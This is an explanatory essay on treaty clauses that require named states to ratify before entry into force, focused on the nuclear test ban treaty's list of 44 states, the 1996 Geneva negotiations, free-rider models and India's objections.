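# Requiring named states to ratify before a treaty takes effect: safeguard or veto

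## How a treaty takes effect, and what naming a state adds

A multilateral treaty is a written agreement among several states under international law. It does not bind them when negotiations end or, as a rule, when they sign it. Each state must first formally consent, and the treaty normally specifies how many states, or which ones, must do so before it takes effect. Most treaties require only a certain number of states, but a few cannot take effect without particular ones. The best-known example is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 (the test ban treaty), which prohibits all nuclear explosions. By late 2026, 179 states had ratified it, but it was still not in force because nine of the 44 states listed at the back of the treaty had not. Supporters regard such lists as a safeguard, while critics think they give every listed state a veto.

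### From a text to a binding treaty

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the rules for making treaties. It took more than ten years to come into force. Under its rules, the negotiating states first adopt a treaty by settling its wording. Adoption requires the agreement of all of them or, at an international conference, two thirds of those voting, and it does not oblige any state to join.

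States negotiated the test ban treaty in the Conference on Disarmament, a body in Geneva that decides by consensus. In 1996 India refused to join the consensus, partly because of the clause on entry into force. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, Australia then took an identical draft to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996. Although India could not stop the adoption, it can still keep the treaty from taking effect because it is one of the 44 states that must ratify it.

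Signature follows adoption. Some agreements bind a state as soon as its representative signs, but if the text requires ratification, a state that has signed can still stay out. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* describes signature in such cases as a sign of willingness to continue the process.

A state formally consents to be bound by a treaty when it ratifies it, not when it signs it, and a government can usually ratify only after approval at home. Many years can pass between signing and ratification. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, James Lindsay describes President Clinton signing for the United States on 24 September 1996. The US Senate voted against ratification three years later, and thirty years after the signing the United States is still only a signatory.

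A ratification normally takes effect when the state deposits the document with the treaty's depositary, the government or organisation that keeps the original treaty and a count of ratifications. The UN Secretary-General is the depositary for more than 500 treaties, according to the United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties Handbook* (2003), a drafting guide by the UN's treaty lawyers. Once the required ratifications are in, there is usually a waiting period of thirty days to a year, which gives governments time to pass the necessary laws. The treaty then enters into force, meaning that it becomes legally binding on the states that have ratified it. States that ratify afterwards are bound from their own later date.

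Under the Vienna Convention, a state that has consented to be bound by a treaty is a "contracting State" and becomes a "party" only when the treaty is in force for it. In this strict sense, the test ban treaty has 179 contracting states and no parties, because it is not yet in force.

Under Article 24 of the convention, a treaty's clauses on ratification, entry into force and the depositary's work apply from the time of adoption. The condition for entry into force can therefore determine whether the treaty takes effect, even though the rest of the text does not yet bind anyone.

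### Kinds of participation condition

Under Article 24, a treaty enters into force in whatever way it provides or the negotiating states agree. If they have settled nothing, the default is that every negotiating state must consent, so any one of them could hold the treaty up. According to the United Nations handbook, this default has never operated for a treaty deposited with the Secretary-General, because universal participation is so hard to get. Drafters instead write a participation condition, meaning any rule on how many or which states must ratify first. The handbook has examples of each main kind.

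| Kind of condition | What has to happen | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Any number of states (a numerical threshold) | A set number of states ratify, whoever they are | Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, 2003: 40 states |
| A weighted share (a weighted threshold) | Ratifying states together hold a set share of something | International Copper Study Group, 1989: 80% of the copper trade |
| Named states | Every state on a list ratifies | Test ban treaty, 1996: 44 states |
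| Named states plus a number | A set number ratify, and particular states are among them | International Centre for Genetic Engineering and Biotechnology, 1983: 24 states, including the centre's host |
| All signatories | Every state that signed ratifies | Treaty establishing the European Economic Community, 1957: six states |

The number of states required varies widely. A 1956 convention against slavery needed two states to join, and the Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, needed sixty. Some treaties combine a number with another kind of condition. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change required at least 55 states to join, including enough industrialised countries to account for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

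Here, a "named state" is any state whose own ratification the treaty requires, whether the treaty identifies it by name or by a description such as "the host state". A weighted threshold requires no particular state on its face, but it may still make one indispensable. If the ratifying states must hold a share *T* of the total, a state with more than 1 − *T* can block the treaty alone, because the others together hold less than *T*. Under copper's 80% threshold, any state with more than a fifth of the trade can do this. A state is pivotal if the condition cannot be met without it. This includes every named state, as well as any state that a weighted threshold makes indispensable, though the latter's position can change as its share does.

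According to the United Nations handbook, negotiators choose the more demanding kinds of condition to ensure that the states a treaty needs are in from the start. These may be the states with the largest interests in the subject, those that contribute the most money, or those needed to carry the treaty out. The handbook adds that such requirements normally delay entry into force.

### What states owe while a treaty waits

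A treaty that is not yet in force still has some legal effect. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a state that has signed must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. A state that has ratified has the same obligation until the treaty enters into force, but only "provided that such entry into force is not unduly delayed". The convention does not specify how long a delay must be to count as undue. After thirty years, a state that ratified the test ban treaty could at least argue that this obligation no longer binds it.

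For a state that has only signed, it is uncertain what counts as making its intention clear. The Arms Control Association, a US group that works for arms control agreements, records that the Trump administration announced in 2018 that it would not seek ratification of the test ban treaty, and that the Biden administration promised in 2021 to work for its entry into force. Article 18 sets out no procedure for deciding whether the first announcement released the United States from its duty as a signatory, or whether the second restored that duty. The article also does not apply to states that never signed the treaty, such as India, Pakistan and North Korea.

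States can go further by agreeing, under Article 25, to apply all or part of a treaty provisionally before it enters into force. The United Nations *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties*, which a UN commission of legal experts completed in 2021, treats provisional application as a legally binding obligation. But unless the states have agreed otherwise, any of them can end it for itself by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party.

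States can also build the systems a treaty needs before it takes effect. The test ban treaty's signatories set up a Preparatory Commission in November 1996, and its staff run a worldwide network of sensors that monitor sound and air for signs of nuclear explosions. The commission counts more than 90% of the planned 337 facilities as operational (CTBTO, 2026). States send it data "on a testing and provisional operational basis", according to a 2025 declaration in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026). However, no state can request an on-site inspection until the treaty is in force.

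The lack of on-site inspections has already mattered. Early in 2026 the United States alleged that China had carried out a very small nuclear test in June 2020 at Lop Nur, its former test site. In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the group's director, Daryl Kimball, calls the seismic data inconclusive. An inspection might have settled the matter if the treaty had been in force and China had been a party to it.

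### What a named state can do that others cannot

No state has to join a treaty. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for an outside state without its consent. Under a numerical threshold, a state that stays out affects only its own legal position, so long as enough others ratify for the treaty to take effect among them.

A named state that declines to ratify stays out of the treaty and also prevents it from binding any other state, including those that have already ratified and want to begin. The legal effect is the same whatever the state's reason. Its government may object to the treaty or want concessions in return for joining, which makes it a holdout in the usual sense, or it may favour the treaty but lack the votes at home to ratify it.

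Russia became the 58th state to ratify the test ban treaty in 2000, according to the CTBTO's *Russian Federation ratifies Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. With the Rome Statute's threshold of sixty, the treaty would have needed only two more ratifications to take effect. It would now bind 179 states, though the nine named states that have not ratified would still be legally free to test. Because its actual rule requires those nine to ratify, it binds no state.

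That comparison assumes that the same states would have ratified under a different rule, and they might not have. A state that ratifies before it knows whether the decisive states will risks being bound by limits that its rivals escape, while those rivals still benefit from the treaty. If the treaty's list of required states includes those rivals, the limits bind them all at the same time or bind nobody. Some of the 179 may have found ratification easy for this reason.

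### The test ban treaty's rule and its count

Under Article XIV, the test ban treaty enters into force 180 days after all the states in its Annex 2 have deposited their ratifications. The negotiators included in the annex the members of the Conference on Disarmament that took part in its 1996 session and appeared in the International Atomic Energy Agency's tables of countries with nuclear power or research reactors. The text in the NPT Briefing Book specifies the December 1995 and April 1996 editions of those tables, then lists the 44 states. Because the editions and names are fixed, the list does not change when a country builds its first reactor or closes its last one.

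The criterion also covers many states without nuclear weapons. Bangladesh, Colombia and Peru, for example, are on the list and have ratified. Of the nine nuclear-armed states, only France and the United Kingdom have ratified. The nine listed states that have not are the other seven nuclear-armed states (China, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States), Egypt and Iran.

Russia ratified the treaty and later withdrew its ratification. Its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, notified the depositary in a letter that appears in the United Nations' *Russian Federation* (2023), and he confirmed there that Russia remains a signatory. The withdrawal took effect on 3 November 2023 and reduced the number of listed states that had ratified from 36 to 35. The Arms Control Association reports that Russia's aim was to "mirror" the position of the United States, and the speaker of the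 Russian parliament's lower house complained during the debate that the Americans had failed to ratify for 23 years. One listed state's failure to ratify thus gave another a reason, or at least a pretext, to withdraw its ratification.

Ratifications by states not on the list do not bring the treaty any closer to taking effect. The most recent, by Tonga on 7 July 2026, completed the treaty's coverage of the Pacific, according to the CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region* (2026). It raised the total number of ratifications from 178 to 179, but nine listed states still had not ratified.

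The ratifying states have few ways to respond. Article XIV lets them hold conferences to decide, by consensus, on measures to speed up ratification, and they have met roughly every two years since 1999. However, the article does not let them waive a listed state's ratification. They also cannot use the treaty's amendment procedure, which opens only after entry into force. Other treaties have softer arrangements, including waivers that let the ratifying states proceed when a condition is unmet.

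### The question

A clause naming the states that must ratify before a treaty takes effect protects early ratifiers from being bound alone, but it also lets one named state block the treaty for all the others. Whether a treaty should include such a clause therefore cannot be settled from the legal text and depends on three points of fact.

- **Whether participation conditions bring other states in.** If governments ratify more readily because they know that their duties will begin only alongside those of the decisive states, a list may gain more members than it costs in delay.
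- **Whether the decisive states could block the treaty anyway.** A powerful state may be able to do so simply by staying away, if the others see no point in going on without it. Naming such a state would then give it little that it did not already have.
- **Whether a treaty in force without those states is worth having.** If a test ban that does not bind the United States, Russia and China achieves nothing, waiting for them loses nothing. If it would bring inspections among the remaining members, or make it harder for the absent states to test, each year of waiting has a cost.

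## The case for naming the states a treaty cannot do without

Governments that insist on naming particular states argue from the treaty's purpose. A test ban exists to stop nuclear tests, and in 1996 diplomats generally believed that eight states could carry one out. A ban that took effect without those eight would stop no tests. Naming states also protects early ratifiers and makes it harder for a rival to stay outside the treaty while benefiting from everyone else's restraint.

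### Binding the states that could test

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT) recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Its other members have promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, and by 1996 they included nearly every other country. India, Israel and Pakistan were among the few that had stayed out, and diplomats believed all three were able to test. A country like Sweden or Japan had already given up what a test ban would forbid, so its ratification required little change from it and removed no danger. Australia and Indonesia proposed that the test ban treaty should take effect once any sixty states had ratified it. Under that rule, it could have done so without any member that had ever exploded a nuclear device.

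According to Rebecca Johnson's *Unfinished Business* (2009), Michael Weston, the British ambassador to the talks, objected to thresholds that set only a number of ratifications. He argued that they gave no assurance that all, or even any, of the countries Britain thought necessary would join. Johnson reported on the talks from Geneva for a group of British non-governmental organisations. She later interviewed the American, British, Chinese and Russian ambassadors, as well as Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the talks in 1996. She thinks the clause naming the required states was a serious mistake, so she had no motive to flatter the people who wanted it.

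David Davis, a Foreign Office minister, set out the British government's position in June 1996 in answer to Robin Cook, the opposition's foreign affairs spokesman. Davis said that to be "a fully effective non-proliferation measure", the treaty needed as parties the declared nuclear-weapon states and every other nuclear-capable state not already barred from testing by another agreement (Hansard, 1996). When Cook asked what a long delay would mean for international security, Davis said only that the earliest practicable start "on the basis of universal adherence" would serve it best.

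The wording about other agreements limits the group to the same eight states. Britain had tried out a formula of this kind in Geneva that March, and it was poorly received. Johnson records that India and Israel complained of being singled out, while Japan and South Africa feared that a new category of nuclear state would undermine the NPT. Egypt and some other Arab governments would accept nothing that seemed to legitimise Israel's arsenal. Longer lists avoided these problems by including the eight among dozens of other states, and Israel, for one, was willing to appear on a list of more than forty. That is why Bangladesh and Peru were on a list aimed mainly at India, Israel and Pakistan.

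The long list also includes a state that the short one would have missed. North Korea belonged to the NPT in 1996, so by the British test it was already bound. It later announced its withdrawal from the NPT, and in 2006 it carried out its first nuclear test. The test ban treaty names it only because it had a research reactor and a seat at the Conference on Disarmament. Any list based on which states are dangerous now could likewise leave out states that become dangerous later.

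China wanted the same eight states to be required to join. *China and the CTBT Negotiations* says the Chinese delegation held out on two issues late in the talks. It was concerned about possible abuse of on-site inspections, and it demanded that every state able to test join before the treaty took full legal force. Sha Zukang, who led the delegation, confirmed to Johnson that binding India, Israel and Pakistan was a very important aim. Johnson's interpretation is that China wanted to be an equal among the five recognised powers and did not want India to gain the same status or become a serious nuclear competitor.

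Some negotiators suspected that China also wanted the clause because delaying the treaty would give it time for more tests. Sha had said that China would stop testing once the treaty was in force. China removed most of that suspicion when it announced a moratorium from 30 July 1996, a day after its last explosion. Sha writes in *US can untie the nuclear knot* (2014) that he has worked ever since for the treaty's early entry into force.

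Russia's reasons are less clear, since India posed little threat to it by staying outside the treaty. Johnson suggests that Moscow wanted to be sure China would join and may have believed that it would not do so without India. The Russians also saw the treaty mainly as a way to place some legal restraint on the three outsiders, which were unlikely to join the NPT soon. During the talks, Johnson (1996), in *The CTBT and the 1997 NPT PrepCom*, reported that Russia and Britain were calling a test ban pointless without all eight states.

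### What the United States would have accepted

The United States also wanted to name states, but only the five recognised nuclear powers. It preferred a rule requiring ratification by forty states, including those five. Washington and London therefore disagreed about which states had to ratify, but neither was willing to let the treaty take effect based only on the number of ratifications.

American diplomats worried that a long list would make the treaty harder to achieve, and they suggested two ways to loosen the requirement. The first was to require ratification by 95% of the listed states instead of all of them. The list then under discussion had 68 states with nuclear facilities, so three could have stayed out, which matched the number of nuclear-capable states outside the NPT. The second was to hold a conference two years after signature, at which the states that had ratified could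 waive the remaining requirements, provided that all five nuclear powers were among them. Mexico's delegation called this "multi-hostage taking" because each of the five would keep its veto. The Americans rejected an Austrian plan to apply the treaty provisionally, arguing that without full legal force, nobody could insist on inspecting a suspected violator.

Washington did not push hard for its own formula. Johnson reported in mid-1996 that it had offered to accept the stricter rule if China and Russia made concessions on inspections. At the end of June, former officials and scientists visited the White House and got a promise that President Clinton would seek something more flexible. Weston then received a call from the G7 summit in Lyon telling him to compromise, but the talks were already ending. In early July the Clinton administration decided to back the existing text because it feared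 that further bargaining would unravel the treaty.

### Why Ramaker kept the strict clause

Ramaker became chairman in January 1996 and had to produce a treaty in time for signature that autumn. He presented the first complete draft on 28 May. It required ratification by 37 states that were to host certain monitoring stations or laboratories, a group that included all eight. Senior Dutch officials told Johnson that China and Russia had refused to negotiate on any chairman's draft without a strict clause of this kind. Ramaker feared that a flat rejection would force the talks to start over. He later said he had meant the 37 as a placeholder, chosen because no delegation had formally proposed it and so none would have to defend it.

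Two days after presenting the draft, he told the conference that there was no clear-cut solution acceptable to all, according to the United Nations' *Disarmament Conference Hears Statements on New Draft Text of Test-Ban Treaty* (1996). He said that some delegations had criticised the formula and others had shown interest in it.

On 20 June he tried a softer version. The strict list would apply for five years. If some listed states had still not ratified by then, 75 ratifications would be enough, unless a state that had ratified called for a conference, which could then bring the treaty into force by a two-thirds vote. Any ratifying state that disagreed with the decision could delay its own membership. China, Russia, Pakistan and Britain rejected the plan at once. The United States, Japan, Israel and even India expressed interest, but none of them pressed for it. Six days later Antonio de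 Icaza, the Mexican ambassador in charge of this part of the talks, asked each delegation whether it could accept the strict clause in the May draft. Only India said no, although several others would have preferred a looser one.

Ramaker then replaced the list of 37 states with the 44 now in Annex 2 and declared the negotiations over. In *Statement from Arms Control Director on Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Negotiations* (1996), the American arms control director called the result a fair judgement of where compromise might lie.

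Ramaker kept consulting governments until August. The Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on a Nuclear Test Ban* (1996) records that he spent much time on entry into force but found no way to bring the delegations closer together. Each solution to the treaty's disputed points seemed to create a new problem, and several delegations warned that they would propose their own amendments if anyone reopened the text. Forty delegations, including all five nuclear powers and Israel, declared that none of them was fully satisfied with the draft but that all would support it. Three years later, in *Statement by The Netherlands*, Ramaker (1999) said that the clause had hardly looked ideal but was "the only outcome generally acceptable". He added that the negotiators had known it might delay the treaty for years.

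Johnson doubts he was right that nothing else would have passed, and some of her evidence is strong. Sha made large concessions on two other issues he had called make-or-break, and he never described entry into force that way. Weston had instructions to be more flexible, though they came too late. A former State Department official also recalled a Russian memo proposing that, if the conference failed, the five nuclear powers should conclude a treaty among themselves and open it to others. If that recollection is accurate, Moscow could have accepted a treaty without India, Israel and Pakistan.

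But few if any of the negotiators in Geneva knew about the memo. In June, Ramaker could see that several governments, three of them nuclear powers, were refusing every softer text he offered, and that India had already said it would not join the treaty in its current form. He would probably lose India if he kept the strict clause, but he might lose Russia, China, Britain and Pakistan if he dropped it. Keeping it was a reasonable choice on that information, even if the three nuclear powers were bluffing.

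### Protection for states that ratify early

For a state with a dangerous neighbour, the order in which countries become bound can matter as much as the content of the ban. Suppose the test ban had taken effect once any sixty states ratified it, and Pakistan had ratified but India had not. Pakistan would have been legally barred from testing while India remained free to test. In May 1998 India did test, and Pakistan followed seventeen days later. Under the treaty, Pakistan would have had to break the ban or first withdraw, which takes six months' notice. The right to withdraw therefore gives an early ratifier some protection, but withdrawal is too slow for a crisis of that kind.

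Only a condition that requires India's ratification could guarantee that Pakistan and India would be bound together. Requiring a larger number of ratifications would not have solved Pakistan's problem, because a hundred other countries could ratify without India. Ramaker's softer plan of June confirms this. Once he allowed the treaty to take effect without the full list, he had to add the right to postpone membership, largely to meet Pakistan's concern.

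These worries were linked. Pakistan watched India, China did not want to accept limits that India escaped, and Russia, if Johnson has read it correctly, wanted to be certain of China. The shorter list that the Americans preferred would have met Russia's concern, but it would have bound China while leaving India free. A list of all eight addresses all of these worries because no state on it has to be bound before the others.

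British diplomats hoped that a strict rule would bring states into the treaty as well as protect them. As Weston explained the plan, the rule would reassure Pakistan enough for it to sign, and India would then hate to be alone outside. In November 1996 Davis told the House of Commons that the clause was designed partly to get India to sign (Hansard, 1996). By then the plan had failed at its first step, because Pakistan had voted for the treaty at the UN General Assembly but announced that it would not sign until the situation in its region allowed. Diplomats took this to mean until India signed. Thirty years later, neither country has signed.

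Pakistan's refusal counts against the argument, because the clause had removed the danger that the treaty would bind Pakistan alone, and Pakistan still stayed out. A government may want to keep its options open, or to avoid even the limited duties of a signatory, whatever its neighbour does. The clause therefore helps only where the fear of being bound alone is the main reason to refuse. That may have been the main concern for Britain and France, which ratified together in April 1998, before any of the other nuclear powers. They knew that the treaty would not bind them until the others had ratified, but they might have ratified without the clause too.

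### Taking away the option to free-ride

A free rider benefits from a treaty without contributing to it. Economists have studied the problem mainly for pollution, where a country gets cleaner air whether or not it has cut its own emissions. Suppose each state that complies gives every state, itself included, a benefit of 1, at a cost to itself of *c*, which is more than 1. If *k* states comply, each of them gets *k* − *c*, while a state outside gets *k*. Joining brings a state only 1 more in benefit and costs it *c*, so it does better outside whatever the others do. Because every government can work this out, none complies.

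Suppose a participation condition keeps the treaty from taking effect until *k* states have ratified, and *k* − 1 have already done so. The next state can no longer stay out and benefit from the others' efforts, because they will make none unless it joins. It gets *k* − *c* if it joins and 0 if it stays out, so it joins if *k* is larger than *c*.

*Creating a Good Atmosphere* (1993), by Jane Black, Maurice Levi and David de Meza, examines minimum ratification requirements for agreements to cut greenhouse gases. In their model, each government knows its own gain from a treaty but is unsure of the others', and a well-chosen minimum number of ratifications can make cooperation much more worthwhile. The uncertainty is a reason for caution about requiring every state to ratify, because the more states a treaty requires, the more likely it is that one of them has too little to gain.

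Carlo Carraro, Carmen Marchiori and Sonia Oreffice asked in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* (2009) why governments that are tempted to free-ride would agree to a minimum participation rule. In their model, countries first settle the minimum number of members, then decide whether to join, and finally choose their policies. Some countries join, and the minimum keeps them in because the treaty would collapse if any one of them left. All countries can accept the rule, including those that do not intend to sign, because outsiders gain from a treaty that keeps its members.

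In these models, only the number of states matters. Naming particular states is useful when one state has a stronger reason than the rest to stay out. Suppose there are five states, and each one that complies gives every state a benefit of 1. Complying imposes a burden of 3 on each of four states and 4 on the fifth.

| Rule for entry into force | Who complies | Each of the four gets | The fifth gets | Total |
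|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Any four states | The four | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| All five, by name | All five | 2 | 1 | 9 |

If any four states are enough, the four with lower costs can start the treaty without the fifth. Each receives 4 in benefits and pays 3. The fifth receives the same 4 and pays nothing. It has no reason to join, because joining would raise its benefit to 5 but cost it 4, leaving it with 1 instead of 4.

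If the treaty names all five states, the fifth can no longer get its 4 without joining. If it refuses, the treaty fails and the fifth state gets 0, so it joins and keeps 1. The others now get 2 each. If joining had cost the fifth state 6, it would have refused, and the other four would have got nothing.

The example also shows how naming states protects early ratifiers. With all five named, no state can lose by ratifying first. If any of the others stays out, the treaty never takes effect and the early ratifier loses nothing, while if they all join, it gains. Without any such condition, a state that complied alone would get 1 − 3 = −2. Under a rule requiring any four states, a state may do better by waiting, since four others might ratify and let it benefit without complying.

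The fifth state would prefer the rule of any four, so it will resist the list while the treaty is under negotiation. Even with the list in the text, the other four could respond to a refusal by writing a new treaty among themselves and still gain 1 each. If the fifth state expects them to do so, it will refuse and wait for its 4. The list therefore works only if the four cannot easily go back on it. The test ban treaty comes close to meeting this standard, because its members can neither waive nor amend the condition before the treaty takes effect. Critics dislike this rigidity, but in the model the fifth state loses by refusing because of it.

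The test ban treaty also departs from the model in what a state loses by refusing. In the model, the fifth state joins because refusal leaves it with nothing, but India could reject the treaty and still get much of the benefit as a free rider. India had stood to gain from an end to Chinese testing, though Johnson noted in 1996 that this incentive was fading because China had nearly finished its programme. China then stopped anyway, and no explosion in breach of its moratorium has been proven since. Listing a state as required puts little pressure on it to ratify when the others will restrain themselves whether or not the treaty takes effect.

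### Two short lists that worked

Some treaties that required every signatory to ratify have still taken effect quickly. Twelve states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty on 1 December 1959. It bans military bases and nuclear explosions on the continent and freezes disputes over territory. Under Article XIII, it could take effect only when all twelve had ratified, which they did by 23 June 1961, less than nineteen months after signature.

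Britain ratified first, in May 1960. Argentina and Chile, whose territorial claims overlap the British one, did not complete their ratifications until the final day. For more than a year, Britain was committed to a freeze on claims while its two rivals were not. This did not put Britain at a disadvantage, because under the clause the freeze began for all three at the same moment.

The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty on 6 February 1922 to end a race in battleship building. The treaty limited the total tonnage of each power's largest warships to 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. To meet these limits, the three biggest navies had to scrap ships, some of them half built. The treaty could take effect only when all five powers had deposited their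 ratifications. The US Senate gave its consent within two months, but the French parliament, where many members resented being given the same limit as Italy, did not finish until July 1923. The treaty took effect on 17 August, when all five ratifications were in.

The US Navy's conduct in the meantime shows how the clause protected an early ratifier. The navy suspended work on the condemned ships two days after signature, a step it could have reversed. It formally cancelled them only on 17 August 1923, the day the other four also became bound.

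However, each list consisted of the governments that had already negotiated and signed the treaty, and India pointed out in 1996 that states named in earlier treaties had always accepted the terms. Neither case can therefore show that a list brings in a state that would otherwise have stayed out. The clauses also added little in law, since the Vienna Convention's later default rule, which requires all the negotiating states to consent, would have had the same effect.

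Compared with a rule of any three powers or any eight signatories, though, the two lists added a good deal. Without the Washington clause, the Americans would have had to consider destroying ships under a treaty that might never bind Japan, and the Senate might not have consented so fast. The clause also caused delay, since France kept the other four waiting for more than a year. The wait was tolerable because France had signed and its government was trying to get the treaty through parliament. Neither list included a state that had announced before signature that it would not join, as India did in June 1996.

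## The case against: any named state can stop the treaty for all

On 20 June 1996 Arundhati Ghose, India's ambassador at the Geneva talks, announced that India could not subscribe to the test ban treaty in its present form. Eight days later Ramaker presented a text that could not take effect without India. Critics of the clause doubt that this could have achieved anything, since India was going to stay out either way. Naming India lets it keep the ban from binding any other state, which it could not have done alone under a numerical threshold.

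### India's objection in 1996

In her speech, recorded in the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Fortieth Plenary Meeting* (1996), Ghose complained that the draft banned only explosions, so states with advanced laboratories could go on improving their weapons by other means, and that it committed no nuclear power to disarm. On India's security, she said that countries around India were continuing their weapon programmes, openly or in secret, and that India would accept no restraint on its capability while others refused to give theirs up. She responded to the suggestion that the treaty should require India's ratification by saying that India would not accept any wording that affected its "sovereign right to decide" whether to join.

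Six days later, on 26 June, India withdrew all its stations from the monitoring network. The draft still listed the 37 hosts of monitoring facilities, so the withdrawal should have removed India from the list. Ramaker then switched to the list of 44, which depends on reactors and on membership of the conference, and India could not withdraw from those.

The Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Forty-Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1996) shows that Ghose returned to this on 20 August. She said a small number of countries had insisted on changing the article after India had made its decision known, "with the clear aim of imposing obligations on India". Her charge was only partly fair, because the May draft had already required India's ratification. Ramaker also had another reason to drop the 37, since many delegations and scientists objected to tying the monitoring network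 to a political dispute. Still, India was back on the list two days after it had said no and left the network.

On 8 August Ghose proposed that the treaty take effect after any 65 states had ratified it, which would have let the others go ahead without India. She warned that India would block consensus in the conference if the text kept it on the list of required states. In January India had wanted the treaty to take effect only after all its members had committed themselves to eliminating nuclear weapons within ten years. Johnson notes that the August proposal apparently dropped this much larger demand.

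Nobody took it up. By then the United States and Russia were defending the text against any change, for fear that it would unravel. They made one exception, agreeing to China's demand that on-site inspections be harder to approve. Johnson reports that this infuriated the Indians, who saw the draft reopened for a recognised nuclear power while their own proposals went unanswered.

American officials doubted India's sincerity. Stephen Ledogar, the US ambassador, said that India opposed the ban only to keep its nuclear option, according to RFE/RL (1996). Munir Akram of Pakistan pointed out that India had not insisted on a link to disarmament when it sponsored the call for a test ban in the UN General Assembly in 1993. The nuclear tests of 1998 and Ghose's own remarks about security suggest that both men were largely right. But this makes the clause look worse, because if India had decided to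 keep its option open, a treaty that required its ratification had very little chance of taking effect, and the governments that insisted on the requirement had been told so.

After India blocked the text in Geneva, its ambassador to the UN, Prakash Shah, promised before the General Assembly debate to "tell the world what the entry-into-force clause is", according to the United Nations' *Press Conference by Permanent Representative of India* (1996). But on 10 September 158 states voted for the treaty, and only Bhutan and Libya joined India in voting against. Ghose then declared that "India will never sign this unequal Treaty, not now, nor later", and that the treaty would never enter into force while it contained the clause.

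### Obligation or pressure

India's legal complaint appears in the August 1996 report of the Conference on Disarmament's committee. India said the article "creates obligations for a country without its consent" and therefore conflicts with customary international law, the rules that bind states through general practice. India had to argue from custom because it has never joined the Vienna Convention. But Article 34 of the convention sets out the same rule, so its text is a fair test of the complaint.

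Under Article 35, a treaty provision creates an obligation for an outside state only if the parties intend it to and the state expressly accepts the obligation in writing.

The test ban treaty's clause sets out what has to happen before the ban binds the states that have ratified, so its legal effect falls on them. It places no duty on India, just as a buyer and a seller who agree that their contract will start only if a neighbour also signs place no duty on the neighbour. While India stays out, it has no obligation to the treaty's members to stop testing, contribute money or even show the limited good faith required of a signatory. It broke no obligation under the treaty when it tested in 1998.

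Ramaker told the committee on 9 August that the article left every state free to decide whether to sign and ratify, and that it placed no binding obligation on any state outside the treaty, listed or not. Richard Starr, the Australian ambassador, did not much like the clause, but he told the conference that it was "simply not accurate" to call it illegal or coercive.

India had a stronger case when it complained of pressure. It suspected that the "measures" which ratifying states may agree on to speed up ratification might include sanctions. Ramaker replied that the word did not refer to action under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers sanctions and the use of force. Egypt and Algeria recorded the same understanding. But the Security Council did apply political pressure. After India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, it urged both countries in Resolution 1172 to join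 the test ban treaty without delay and without conditions.

International law permits this sort of pressure, so the legal complaint fails. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, coercion of a state voids a treaty only if it involves the unlawful threat or use of force.

India's point that earlier treaties had named only states that accepted their terms still holds. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, required ratification by the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, all of which wanted it, and by any forty other states. It took effect in 1970, less than two years after signature, although France and China did not join until 1992. Johnson thinks that if its drafters had listed every state with nuclear capabilities in 1968, it would probably never have taken effect.

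Requiring an unwilling state to ratify can also harden its refusal. In early June 1996 George Perkovich, an American expert on South Asia's nuclear politics, sent a memo to people involved in the talks. He expected the treaty to become an explosive issue in Indian politics if its fate depended on India, and he advised leaving India's leaders room to sign later. The British ambassador, Weston, took the opposite course. At a meeting on 26 June he reportedly described India as "wriggling on the end of a hook", and Ghose answered that India was no longer a colony. Several diplomats present blamed Weston's remarks for the final breakdown with India. India had probably made up its mind before then, so the exchange may not have affected the outcome in 1996, but it made it more embarrassing for any Indian government to change course later.

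### Delegations that saw it coming

Other delegations shared India's objection. Australia had argued since early in the talks for requiring a simple number of ratifications, so that no single state's politics could block the treaty. On the day of Ghose's June speech, Spain's ambassador asked the conference not to jeopardise an early start by insisting on ratification by states whose participation seemed essential. Nigeria also favoured a simple number and warned that a long delay might damage the treaty and any later nuclear agreements.

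Mexico called the article the treaty's "most serious shortcoming" in the committee report. It objected that entry into force depended on the will of each of the 44 states, and that states that had ratified could not start without the rest. Cuba noted that some very poor countries would have to ratify before the treaty could begin. In the General Assembly, one delegation said the rigid clause "virtually guaranteed indefinite hibernation".

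Iran made the most specific forecast. In August 1996 its delegation pointed to strong signs that the majority in the US Congress opposed the treaty, and said that this already cast doubt on ratification by the nuclear powers. The Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999. Iran signed the treaty but, despite its own warning, has never ratified it.

Pakistan defended the clause in the same report. It called the ban an "all or nothing" treaty, because if one capable state kept the right to test, the others would too. This is a serious argument about what a test ban needs to last, but it depends on accepting "nothing" as an outcome, and most of the delegations in the room did not accept that.

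### The next treaty on the agenda

The conference was meant to turn next to a treaty banning the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons, usually called the fissile material treaty. This raised the same problem because a production ban matters most for the few states that might still be producing. A draft submitted by the United States in May 2006 required ratification by only the five recognised nuclear powers. India, Israel and Pakistan, whose inclusion had caused the trouble with the test ban, would have had no power over when the new treaty took effect. Washington had preferred to name the same five states in the test ban in 1996.

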